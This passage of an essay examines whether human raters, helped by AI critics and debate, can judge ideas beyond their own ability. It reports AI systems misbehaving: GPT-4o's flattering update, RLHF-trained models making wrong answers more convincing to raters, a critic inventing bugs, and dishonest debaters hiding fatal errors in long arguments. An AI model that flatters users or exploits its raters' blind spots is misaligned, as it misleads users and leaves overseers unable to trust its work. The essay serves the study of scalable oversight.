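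Something similar happened in April 2025 in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. On 24 April OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and finished the next day. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday 28 April it started restoring the previous version.

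OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that developers had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the company believes that the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

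Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of them measured flattery. The small number of users who tried it also seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the good results, a decision it later called wrong.

The user trial could hardly have caught the fault, since it relied on thumbs and preferences, much like the training signal it was supposed to check. The testers had only an impression to go on, but it was right. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the mistake to focusing too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records only that someone enjoyed an answer, and people can enjoy answers that are bad for them.

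The episode is evidence about human ratings, but it is imprecise. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, made several changes at once, and describes no experiment that isolates the effect of the buttons. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for users' feedback has misled people in real products, but they think the danger is less well established for feedback from paid annotators.

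### Yudkowsky's argument about a flawed verifier

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher known for arguing that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, thinks the problem gets worse as models improve. In a 2023 conversation, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said to him that checking is much easier than producing in most fields. Yudkowsky agreed, but said this is because people in those fields can try a solution out or already know what a good one looks like. A biologist can test a predicted protein structure with crystallography. Nobody can test a plan for controlling a superintelligence this way, because the plan's failures would appear only once the system was too dangerous to test.

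He thinks approval is a poor substitute for a test because every judge has weaknesses. If developers keep making a model smarter until he starts approving its proposals, he expects it to have learned to fool him. He has watched other people fall for arguments he could see through, and he concludes that he must have similar blind spots. So approval becomes less reliable as the model improves, unless the judge improves too.

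Patel suggested that concrete proposals, written in something close to code, would be easier to judge than general positions. Yudkowsky answered that people could not tell from the code how a system would behave once it was much smarter. He had already pointed out that he and Paul Christiano, both honest, had disagreed about alignment for a decade, and observers had not been able to settle who was right. Patel later suggested asking for a mathematical proof. Yudkowsky replied that deciding which theorem to prove is nearly the whole problem, and that people would have to trust the AI's explanation of what the theorem meant. Patel then proposed publishing each idea and letting everyone attack it, and Yudkowsky said the field already does this.

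Patel's best objection was that a model of roughly human ability would need to be very sophisticated at deception for all this to go wrong. This weakens Yudkowsky's more dramatic scenarios, in which an AI plans against the people it advises, but ordinary selection can cause the problem without any plan. The small models that Wen and colleagues trained presumably weren't trying to deceive anybody, yet their wrong answers became more convincing because the reward favoured that.

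Whether the argument succeeds for a particular task depends on how often the model produces good ideas that the rater approves and how often it produces bad ideas that she approves. Suppose one in 10,000 outputs is a superhuman idea, and the rater recognises 95% of these. Suppose also that one in 1,000 outputs is a bad idea that she mistakes for a good one. Then only about 9% of the outputs she approves are good. If training makes approved outputs more common without changing the proportion of good to bad among them, she will eventually approve nearly everything the model writes, but still only about 9% of it will be good.

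Suppose developers build a stronger model that writes good ideas ten times as often. If its chance of fooling her only doubles, about a third of the approved ideas are good, which is a large improvement. If that chance goes up fiftyfold, to 1 in 20, the share falls to about 2%. Yudkowsky's argument holds only if a model's ability to fool the rater grows faster than its ability to have good ideas.

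On checkable work, this doesn't seem to have happened. In Iyengar's comparison of programming models, GPT-4o's mistakes were harder to catch than a weaker model's, but its accepted programs were still better overall. Gao and colleagues found that a model with 6 billion parameters exploited its reward model no more than one with 1.2 billion. But they tried only those two sizes, and they warn that their formulas may break down for models that can deliberately manipulate the reward model.

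Superhuman ideas are a harder case because they start out so rare that even an uncommon trick can appear far more often. Tricks may also spread faster in training, because a habit of inventing statistics can earn reward on thousands of different prompts, while a good idea about batteries earns it only on prompts about batteries. Yudkowsky seems mostly right about superhuman ideas, even if one rejects his view of where AI is heading.

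### Stopping early, fresh ratings and slower raters

The simplest defence is to optimise less. True quality rises before it falls, so developers can stop near the peak. In Gao's experiments, the usual RLHF penalty on distance from the starting model had about the same effect as stopping early, and it did not improve the best quality reachable at a given distance. Finding the peak requires some measure of true quality, which developers lack for ideas that raters judge badly.

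Stopping training early enough to keep convincing errors rare will tend to keep brilliant ideas rare too. To make a 1-in-10,000 output certain, training has to move the model by a divergence of log(10,000), or 9.2. For a one-in-a-million output, the divergence is 13.8, and under the rule that Aouad and colleagues propose, developers would need at least a million comparisons before allowing that much movement. The true requirement may be lower, because real reward models can generalise from one response to another in ways that the simplified model rules out.

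Developers can also collect fresh ratings as training goes on and fit a new reward model to what the model now writes. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting the same distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds

β · d · log k

to the final quality. Ten rounds add 2.3βd, and it takes 100 rounds to double that. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up, which they did not test. Fresh ratings correct a reward model that has strayed beyond its data, but they leave the loss to ordinary noise untouched. Combining several reward models, or scoring cautiously where the data are thin, also reduces the damage, according to work that Aouad and colleagues cite. None of this helps when the raters themselves are wrong. The thumbs-ups in the GPT-4o episode came from people using ChatGPT, and they helped make the flattery worse.

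The remaining option is better raters. A passage of 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace, and the raters in Wen's study had three minutes. The reference answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so ordinary readers could get these questions right. Wen and colleagues did not test whether more time or more skill would have removed the effect, but on this task more time would probably have removed much of it.

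Slower rating is expensive, but a large AI company could pay for it. Spending 20 minutes on every output in InstructGPT's 33,000 rankings would have taken between 44,000 and 99,000 hours, or about seven to fifteen months of full-time work for its 40 contractors. The extra time helps when the rater would eventually find the mistake herself, as a patient reader would find that an invented statistic is nowhere in the passage. If she lacks the knowledge to see why an argument fails, she may approve it however long she spends reading. She then needs someone to point out the flaw, and researchers hope AI critics and debaters can do that.

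## Whether help from AI lets people judge more

Paul Christiano extends the original argument by pointing out that a flaw can be hard to find but easy to confirm. If a second AI model searches for flaws, people only have to confirm what it finds, and they might be able to supervise models whose work they could not judge alone. Researchers call methods with this aim scalable oversight.

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Jan Leike argues that if evaluation is easier than generation, people with an AI assistant have an advantage over an AI generator about as smart as the assistant. Developers could use that advantage to train models on harder and harder tasks. Leike doesn't expect this to work indefinitely, but he thinks it only has to work long enough for people to supervise a lot of alignment research.

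### What a confirmed flaw proves

A commenter pointed out to Christiano that fixing reported flaws one by one never shows that none are left, and that fixing one flaw can bring back another. The commenter gave the example of a medical test. A test that always comes out positive never misses a case, and one that always comes out negative never raises a false alarm. It is harder to avoid both faults at once, and a helper who reports them one at a time gives little idea of how far the test is from doing so.

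Wentworth also doubted that people can reliably confirm flaws that are pointed out to them. Juries are notoriously unreliable, he said, so there must be cases where one lawyer points out a flaw in the other's argument and the jurors still can't see it. Someone replied that juries could be unreliable for other reasons. To support his point, Wentworth would have to show that jurors misjudge the arguments they hear, not only that they get the facts wrong.

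The helper also has to be very good if good ideas are rare. Suppose one idea in 10,000 is good, and the rater from earlier approves 95% of good ideas and 5% of bad ones. Suppose also that a helper prevents some of her mistaken approvals by exposing a flaw, and never talks her out of a good idea.

| Mistaken approvals prevented | Her false positive rate | Share of approved ideas that are good |
|---|---|---|
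| None | 5% | 0.2% |
| 25% | 3.75% | 0.25% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| 99% | 0.05% | 16% |
| 99.8% | 0.01% | 49% |

### Critiques written by a model

The simplest kind of help is a written critique of an answer's faults. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models at OpenAI to write critiques by imitating ones that contractors had written. Each answer was a summary of one aspect of a story or article. Contractors then looked for faults in summaries of passages that were mostly two or three thousand words long. Some worked alone, and others saw up to eight of the model's critiques, which they could use, edit or ignore.

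With help, contractors found about 50% more faults in about the same time. But they might have been accepting criticisms that only sounded right, so the researchers also had people write misleading summaries, each with a subtle fault that the writer recorded. Contractors found the planted fault 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with help. The writers judged 73% of the criticisms contractors made alone to be valid, and 71% of those they made with help, so help did not make the criticisms much less accurate.

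People who had help still missed most of the planted faults. The critiques exposed about a quarter of those that people would otherwise have missed, which corresponds roughly to the second row of the table. Leike thought the 50% figure was surprisingly strong, given that the model wasn't superhuman and the task isn't hard for people. He also suggested a less exciting explanation, that the contractors weren't very careful and even a modest model can catch random flaws. If so, the experiment shows that models can make up for inattention, but it is weaker evidence about whether people could follow criticism of an idea they don't understand.

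A critic also has to put the faults it detects into words. Saunders and colleagues compared how well their models could tell that an answer was faulty with how well they could state the fault. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, even of their own answers, which were harder to criticise than smaller models' answers. But the researchers saw no clear sign that the models' ability to state faults was catching up with their ability to detect them. Leike found the gap surprisingly small, and OpenAI then struggled to reproduce it cleanly in toy tasks and code, but he worried that it didn't shrink as models grew. If a model writes convincing bad answers and no critic can explain what is wrong with them, raters will keep rewarding those answers.

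### Invented bugs

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, applied the idea to code that ChatGPT had written. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code, described each one, and were supposed to check that an existing AI critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used these ratings to train a critic, CriticGPT, with RLHF.

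CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers were contractors with a median of five years' Python experience, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. On mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The researchers thought the reviewers did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and also because they sometimes didn't know the code libraries involved.

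But CriticGPT reported nonexistent bugs much more often than people did. Critics that made more complaints caught more real bugs but also invented more. The best compromise was to have a person edit the model's draft, deleting bad comments and occasionally adding one. These pairs wrote more complete critiques than people alone and invented fewer bugs than the model alone, though still more than people did.

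The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which were not about code. When the critic reported a problem, a person who read its critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. When second contractors rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they rated only 6% of them that low. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the 24% covers only answers where the critic had reported a problem. About three quarters of those reports didn't lead to a substantially lower rating.

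When an AI reports a bug that doesn't exist, it wastes some of a programmer's time, but she can usually run the code to check. An invented objection to a research idea does more harm, because a rater who can't tell it from a real one will turn down good ideas. Unusual ideas also attract plausible objections, as AlphaGo's move 37 did from professional players.

McAleese and colleagues did not test whether training on the improved ratings produces a better model. They also did not look at bugs spread over many lines, which may be hard to explain even after they are found.

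### When the helper is wrong

Studies from 2026 show that people gain a lot from an AI's help when the AI is right and less when it is wrong. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether court cases met the legal requirements for a ruling against a defendant who had not responded. With an AI assistant, they worked faster and were at least as accurate on nearly every requirement. They sometimes relied on it too much but caught most of its mistakes. This is a favourable case because reviewers can check the assistant's claims against the documents.

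Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, recruited more than 420 members of the public and focused on harder questions, where the model GPT-5-mini was least confident. When people saw the model's two likeliest answers with short explanations, their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. They improved by 17 percentage points on questions the model had got right and by five on questions it had got wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance.

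In another kind of help, GPT-5-mini split each question into about nine smaller ones. People answered those on which its confidence was low, and the model combined the results. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long passages but lowered it by 41.7 points on graduate-level science questions. The test included at most about 15 of these science questions, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

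Splitting the question made no difference when the task was to spot deception, because the model divided conversations by subject, for example into questions about gardening advice. None of its questions were about whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously, and people can't confirm a flaw if the model helping them directs them elsewhere.

### Judging a critique of a critique

A critique can be wrong, and another critic can point out its errors. Saunders and colleagues compare adding critics to moving up a hierarchy of complexity classes. In their analogy, people who rate answers directly can supervise problems like those in NP. Judging critiques of answers lets them supervise problems one level higher, and judging critiques of critiques raises the level again.

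In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) tested whether people find it easier to critique answers than to produce them, and easier still to critique the critiques. (This is a different group from the Wen and colleagues who studied misleading models.) They gave 32 graduates five tests of 64 multiple-choice questions. Some people answered a question directly. Others read two of those answers, with the reasoning, and gave their own verdict. A third set read two answers and two critiques before deciding.

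| Test | Direct answer | Critique | Critique of critiques | Majority of five direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University English | 49% | 58% | 61% | 56% |
| School mathematics | 66% | 83% | 91% | 82% |
| Chinese reading | 72% | 79% | 84% | 80% |
| Figure puzzles | 65% | 75% | 80% | 78% |
| Civil service exam | 70% | 84% | 86% | 84% |

Accuracy rose at every level. But a critique of critiques draws on five people's work, so the fair comparison is with a majority vote of five direct answers. Compared with that vote, it has an advantage of about nine points in mathematics, five in each of the language tests, and one or two questions out of 64 in the other two tests.

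The same people then judged the work of AI models on tests that were too hard for most of them. On difficult mathematics they scored 44% alone, and the larger of the two models, Qwen2.5-72B, scored 63%. People scored 69% after reading pairs of the model's answers, 70% when they also read its critiques, and 66% when they read its critiques of those critiques as well. In all four combinations of two tests and two models, at least one extra level lowered people's accuracy. The drops were only one to three questions, too few to show that extra levels do harm, but the results give little reason to expect steady gains from adding more.

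The mathematics result is still encouraging for Leike's principle. People who got fewer than half the questions right on their own did better than a clearly stronger model when they used only that model's work. However, these were exam questions with a single right answer, and the model had answered each one correctly at least once, because the researchers left out questions it always got right or always got wrong.

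A critic mostly chooses between the answers it is given. In an experiment where AI models criticised AI answers, Qwen2.5-14B found the right answer only about 1% of the time when both answers it read were wrong.

### Debate

A critic that finds no mistakes may not have searched hard. Irving and colleagues proposed debate partly to reward it for searching. Two copies of a model read the same question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, and a person decides which copy gave the most true and useful information. One copy wins only if the other loses, so training rewards each for exposing the other's mistakes.

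*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might work for a large change to a program. The reviewing model claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The model that wrote the code traces through the function and gets the right value. The reviewer objects that the trace is wrong about what a library function does, and the writer cites the library's documentation. The reviewer answers that the documentation is for a different version from the one in use. The judge can then settle the argument by looking up the version number, without reading the rest of the code.

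Irving and colleagues also gave debate a theoretical form, in which the judge is a polynomial-time algorithm H. Working alone, H can answer questions in P. If one model offers it an answer to check, it can settle questions in NP. If an opponent can then reply, it can settle whether there is an answer to which nobody has a good objection. With more turns, the question q becomes

there is an x₁ such that for every x₂ there is an x₃ … such that H(q, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) accepts

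where the x's are the debaters' statements in order. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the judge can settle anything in PSPACE. This is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains both NP and co-NP, and most theorists think it is much larger than either.

Counting primes shows how debate can let a judge check a claim without doing the whole calculation. Suppose Alice says there are 170 primes below 1,000, when there are really 168. She must then say how many are below 500 and how many are above. If her two figures add up to 170, at least one is false, and Bob points to it. Alice then has to split that half in the same way. After ten rounds she is making a claim about a single number, which the judge can test. For numbers up to 2^100, the debate takes 100 rounds, while testing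 every number would take about 10^30 tests. If Alice gives the true count and stays truthful, Bob never has a false half to point to.

In theory this also deals with the objection that nobody can confirm the absence of flaws. Suppose Alice says that a 3-SAT formula has no solution, and Bob wins if he produces one. If he doesn't, the judge can believe Alice, as long as Bob would certainly have found any solution that existed.

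The theorem assumes that he would. Both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and the judge never makes a mistake. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* explains that the judge trusts the answer because she knows the debaters are playing optimally, not because she has verified it. A commenter there objected that real machines presumably can't solve problems outside P, so they can't play optimally, and the proof would not cover any model people could build. Another replied that it is still useful to know what happens at the optimum, as it is with other learning methods that have such proofs.

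Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy. They say debate depends on whether it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which only experiments can show. Their first experiment used a program as the judge. It had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing programs chose the pixels.

### Errors that nobody can find

Debates have to break problems down because a full explanation may be too long. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that when a short piece of reasoning by an AI is expanded into steps simple enough for a person to judge, it can become too long for even the AI to write out. The debaters therefore explore only a small part of it, and a dishonest debater can exploit this.

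In 2020, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people as both debaters and judges (*Debate update*). They found several problems with the rules and fixed all but one. The remaining problem was that a dishonest debater could often make an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate.

Suppose a debater supports a false claim with an argument of 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong, and she doesn't know which. Her opponent may be sure that the conclusion is false, but he has to name the bad step, and a guess will be right one time in 1,000. If the judge lets him win without naming it, he can also beat every honest argument of that length. Christiano's case for confirming flaws doesn't help here, because it assumes somebody has already found the flaw.

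Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules so that the opponent no longer has to find the error. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover must then pick a subclaim and say whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. In the 1,000-step argument, the estimator can give every step a slightly lower probability, and together these reductions make the conclusion doubtful. A prover that doesn't know where the error is can't reliably show that any of these probabilities is unreasonable.

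The researchers prove that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover without needing much more computing power. An honest prover can also win, but only if its argument is stable, meaning small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't greatly change the probability of the conclusion.

Many correct arguments fail this condition. If a conclusion depends on 1,000 independent steps all being right, it is about 90% likely when each step is 99.99% likely, but about 37% likely when each is 99.9% likely. Nobody can judge the steps of a research argument precisely enough to tell these cases apart. The protocol therefore rejects such arguments even when they are true, and favours conclusions with several separate lines of support, such as a program that passes many different tests.

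The guarantee mainly covers questions whose correct answer, whether yes or no, has a proof that someone could check with the help of human judgement. This is a narrower range than PSPACE. The paper's last three authors found that an earlier version defined stability wrongly, and the July 2026 version contains their correction to the theorem.

### How debate works with human judges

Many experiments on debate have used questions about a text that only the debaters can read. Carro, Mester and colleagues summarise them in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). In this setting, Akbir Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and that training or selecting the debaters for persuasiveness made the judges more accurate. This suggests that persuasive skill helps the honest side more than the dishonest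 one. But when the judge can see everything the debaters see, debate doesn't consistently do better than letting the judge answer directly.

Carro and colleagues ran the newest test with human judges. In each debate, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement about a little-known development in science or technology, and another copy argued for a false one. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. The judges were members of the public, who each chose a statement before and after reading a single debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other people questioned a single adviser, which argued for whichever statement the researchers had assigned to it, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

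Debate clearly moved judges toward the correct answers, but the evidence that it works better than a single adviser is weaker. The percentages correspond to 53 of 92 judges being correct after debate and 39 of 80 after the adviser, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The debate group also started with lower accuracy, so it had more room to improve. Its accuracy after debate was still only 57.6%, not much better than a coin toss, on questions that an expert could have settled.

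Combining people's judgements improved accuracy. A majority vote among people who had read a debate was right 62.5% of the time, and weighting the votes by confidence raised this to 65.3%. Letting the judges discuss the question afterwards did not improve accuracy. More confident judgements were more accurate, and the most confident 28% were right 75% of the time.

Nobody had trained these debaters to win. Training would make both the honest and the dishonest side more persuasive and might teach them to exploit the judges' weaknesses, as RLHF taught models to do with raters in Wen and colleagues' experiments.

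### What happens as the gap in ability grows

Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) measured how well oversight holds up as the overseen system gets stronger. They used Elo ratings to measure strength in four games: the party game Mafia, debate, hiding backdoors in code, and wargames. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that, of the four, debate had the highest success rate at a given gap in strength, but every method's success rate fell as the gap widened.

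They were interested in nested oversight, in which each system supervises a somewhat stronger one, and so on up a chain. A simplified calculation shows why a chain can help. Suppose that checking is easier than generating by an amount worth 400 Elo points, so that an overseer succeeds against a system as strong as itself 91% of the time. If the system is stronger by some gap, the chance of success is

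1 / (1 + 10^((gap − 400)/400))

Suppose the strongest system is 800 points above the people at the bottom of the chain, and every link has to succeed.

| Links in the chain | Gap at each link | Success at each link | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 400 | 50% | 25% |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 100 | 85% | 27% |

Four links work best, because more links give the chain more places to fail. If the gap is 1,600 points, the best chain succeeds only 11% of the time. If checking has no advantage, extra links only lower the chance of success. The 400 points are invented, but the calculation suggests that Leike's principle needs to specify how much easier judging is than producing. Even if judging is easier in every field, the size of the advantage determines how far above their own level people can supervise.

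### Which ideas help moves into grade two

Help most clearly moves work from grade three to grade two when the work is too long for the rater to check alone, such as a large program or a report with one invented statistic. A critic can point the rater to the error so that she can check it herself. An idea can make the same move if the dispute about it comes down to a fact that both sides have to accept, such as the version of a software library.

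Ideas that she can't understand sometimes move out of grade three too, as in the mathematics results, but the gains so far are modest. She has to follow the objection and the reply, even if she couldn't have come up with either. Long arguments in which every step has to be right mostly stay in grade three. Under the prover-estimator rules she would reject them, which protects her from the bad ones but means she also rejects good ones.

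Critics and debaters are better suited to showing that an idea is bad than that it is brilliant. A dull proposal may have no flaw for them to point out. To prefer a great idea to a merely sound one, the rater has to judge how much each would matter if it worked, and often no single fact determines that.

Argument can't help people judge an idea if the deciding evidence doesn't exist yet. Two models could debate the slow side effects of Leike's imagined drug, but neither would have anything to show the judge. Irving and colleagues similarly point out that debating whether a coin landed heads or tails is useless if nobody ever reveals the result.

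## Whether a learned judge can go beyond the people who trained it

Even with help from an AI critic, people can read only a small part of what a model writes during training. In RLHF, a reward model scores the rest. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, places reward models between human judgement of every answer and training signals that don't come from people. If a reward model learned to judge better than its raters, it could reward a superhuman idea that they would have rejected, so training may not be limited to what raters can recognise.

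A learned judge can fairly easily become more reliable than any single rater, because fitting it to many raters' choices averages out the mistakes that differ between raters. It still learns the mistakes most raters share.

Any larger improvement has to come from what the reward model learned before it was trained on ratings. Developers usually build a reward model from a language model, which was trained on far more text than any rater has read. The ratings might then only need to teach it which qualities people want, out of those it can already recognise. This works only if the model can recognise good answers that it seldom writes.

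### Whether models check better than they produce

*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) separates factual, computational and aesthetic versions of the generation-verification gap. A model has a factual gap if it confirms that Paris is the capital of France more reliably than it names the capital when asked. Most specialists expect a computational gap for NP-complete problems. The aesthetic gap is between recognising that Shakespeare's prose is brilliant and being able to write it. Judging a research idea is probably closest to the aesthetic version, which is also the hardest to measure.

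Davidson and colleagues measured the factual one. They invented 150 facts, such as that something called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, and wrote ten paraphrases of each. They trained eight models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on the paraphrases, a smaller and a larger one from each of four families. As training went on, they asked each model to name the cure, to confirm the right cure and to reject a wrong one.

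In every family, the models learned to verify a fact before they could produce it. For a while, verification was well above chance while generation was still near zero. More training usually closed the gap, though not for one of the small models. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the models soon lost the ability to produce the invented ones, but their verification declined slowly and levelled off higher.

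A judge with this kind of memory can keep accepting an answer that is no longer correct. When the researchers changed a fact and trained the models on the new version, the models produced only the new answer but confirmed both the old and new ones. The new training data had not indicated that the old answer was now wrong.

Models as large as GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 show a similar pattern on real facts. Davidson and colleagues asked them about stock market closing prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time, accepted a right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. If it judged its own answers equally well, 87% of those it approved would be right, up from 50%, although its own mistakes are probably harder for it to reject. If it judged ideas with the same accuracy and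 only one in 10,000 were good, fewer than 0.1% of the ideas it approved would be good.

The gap between verifying a fact and producing it depends on how often the training data mention the fact. A model needs more mentions to produce a fact than to verify it. Superhuman ideas don't appear in the training data, so this gap doesn't help the model judge them.

The computational gap is more promising. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) describes an experiment with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. Finding one is an NP-complete problem. Models learned to verify cycles accurately without learning to generate them, so a learned judge can recognise answers it could not have written, at least when every training example was labelled by an exact rule.

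### When the gap vanishes or reverses

Other studies have found no gap between judging and producing, or a gap in the opposite direction. Davidson and colleagues cite work in which models were no better at verifying the answers to a set of factual questions than at producing them. Other research finds that models can write things they cannot tell apart from bad imitations.

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, compared two ways for one small model to judge another's answers. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one, so 0.5 is guessing. Asking the second model directly whether the answer was correct scored between 0.51 and 0.60 on four tests. Having it answer the question itself and comparing the two answers scored between 0.76 and 0.90. The direct question was a crude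 test, because the model had to give a verdict without training or room to reason. Still, if a judge can check an answer only by answering the question itself, it can't recognise a correct answer that it would not have reached.

The researchers' own method needs only the first model's answer, and measures how low a probability the judging model assigns to its words. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, a same-size judge from another model family worked as well as a much stronger one. The two families had apparently learned different things and made different confident mistakes. On TriviaQA, an open-ended quiz, a more knowledgeable judge did better. Pairs in which the judge was much more accurate scored 0.78, against 0.59 for closely matched pairs. One pair whose accuracy differed by a single percentage point scored 0.42, worse than guessing.

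A peer can catch mistakes it doesn't share. Gorbett and Jana did not test a judge weaker than the model it judged, which is the case that matters most here. Their measure would also penalize originality, since a correct answer that surprises the judge looks like a mistake.

### Writing the standard

Developers also use language models to write the standards by which others judge, such as answer keys, marking schemes and tests. Models are much worse at this than at applying a standard. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave models a list of 15 words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". The models judged whether each word fitted the rule and, in a separate task, listed all the words that did. Both tasks used the same score, which reaches 1 only if a model picks every word that fits and no others. As model size grew from 3 to 72 billion parameters, the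 score rose from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging single words and from 0.26 to 0.48 for listing them.

The difference was larger in programming. Models that were good at judging whether a given program was correct wrote tests that accepted only 19% to 42% of correct programs. The tests caught nearly all the wrong programs because they rejected most programs, right or wrong. Some required behaviour that the task did not mention, and many had the wrong expected output for a sensible input.

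Most of these models had to answer without reasoning first. When GPT-5.1 could reason first, its gap on the word lists almost disappeared, because it could apply the stated rule to each word. Reasoning did not help it write better tests, where there was no short rule to apply.

Writing a complete standard requires thinking of every kind of answer that should pass, which is itself generation. The writer is likely to leave out superhuman ideas, and reviewers are unlikely to notice the omission. Chen and colleagues found that models spotted a wrong entry planted in an answer key several times as often as a missing one. Their best remedy was to discard any set of tests that rejected a program already known to be correct, but there is no known correct example of an idea that nobody has had yet.

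### From easy problems to hard ones

People can train a judge on examples without writing down the standard it should apply. Researchers have tried training a reward model on problems that people can judge and then using it on problems that people cannot. They call this easy-to-hard generalisation. If judging is easier than producing, a judge might generalise further beyond its training than a generator does.

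Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, using competition mathematics problems graded from level 1 to level 5. They trained a reward model to judge each step of solutions to problems at levels 1 to 3. They then used it to train another model on problems from all five levels, without supplying answers for levels 4 and 5. That model solved 34.0% of a 500-problem test. A model that had imitated worked solutions from every level solved 31.4%, and the best earlier result from reinforcement learning was 33.0%.

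Those totals hide where the improvement happened. Sun and colleagues ran the experiment with two sets of training data.

| Training data | Levels 1–3, before and after | Levels 4–5, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| People labelled the steps | 28.2% → 45.4% | 12.2% → 14.9% |
| A program estimated the labels | 44.1% → 53.8% | 14.9% → 16.0% |

The test had about 260 hard problems, so the gains on them were roughly seven extra problems in one case and three in the other. Most of the improvement was on problems like those the judge had trained on.

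Using the reward model to choose among many answers worked better. With 1,024 answers to each problem, weighted by their scores, a larger model solved 52.5% of the problems, compared with about 46% for a plain majority vote among 256 answers. The advantage was greatest on the harder problems. In programming, a judge trained only on introductory exercises chose one of 16 programs for each harder problem. With this judge, the larger model solved 32 of 300 interview-level problems and three of 100 competition problems, compared with 18 and one when it gave its single most likely answer.

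This is decent evidence that judging skill extends a little way to harder problems. Mathematics is a favourable case, though, because a step of algebra is valid for the same reasons at level 5 as at level 2, so the judge mostly had to recognise familiar steps in longer solutions.

A later survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), concludes that existing reward models generalise poorly, and that ones trained on intermediate mathematics may fail on harder questions. Reward models also do worse on answers written in another model's style, which matters for RLHF because training changes the style of the answers.

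*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) replaced the answer key with a judge model that had no access to it. Across a full mathematics training set, training on the judge's scores improved a model as much as training on the key. The researchers then used only the 1,758 of 5,584 problems that the starting model had solved in at most three of eight tries. On these, the judge's scores still improved the model, but by less and more slowly than the key did. So the judge was less useful on problems near the edge of the model's ability, where a superhuman idea would be.

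### Weak teachers and strong students

In easy-to-hard experiments the training labels are right, but they cover only easy cases. People supervising a superhuman model would also give wrong labels. Leike and Sutskever's team at OpenAI studied that problem by letting a small model play the part of the person. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, making mistakes as it went. They trained a much larger model on those flawed labels, and trained another copy of the large model on correct ones to see the best it could do. They then calculated the share of the gap that the student recovered:

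(student − teacher) / (best possible − teacher)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the best possible model 90%, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and that model. A student that only copied its teacher would also be right 60% of the time, and would recover none of the gap.

The student models nearly always beat their teachers. On 22 language tasks, a GPT-4 student with a teacher at about the level of GPT-2 typically recovered around half the gap between the teacher's performance and its own when trained on correct answers. An extra training term that rewarded the student for keeping its own confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. Results on chess puzzles were mixed, but improved when each model in a series taught a slightly larger one.

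The third task, which RLHF depends on, was predicting which ChatGPT answers people would prefer. The students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Using a series of models, which had helped in chess, did not help here. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably scale poorly to superhuman models.

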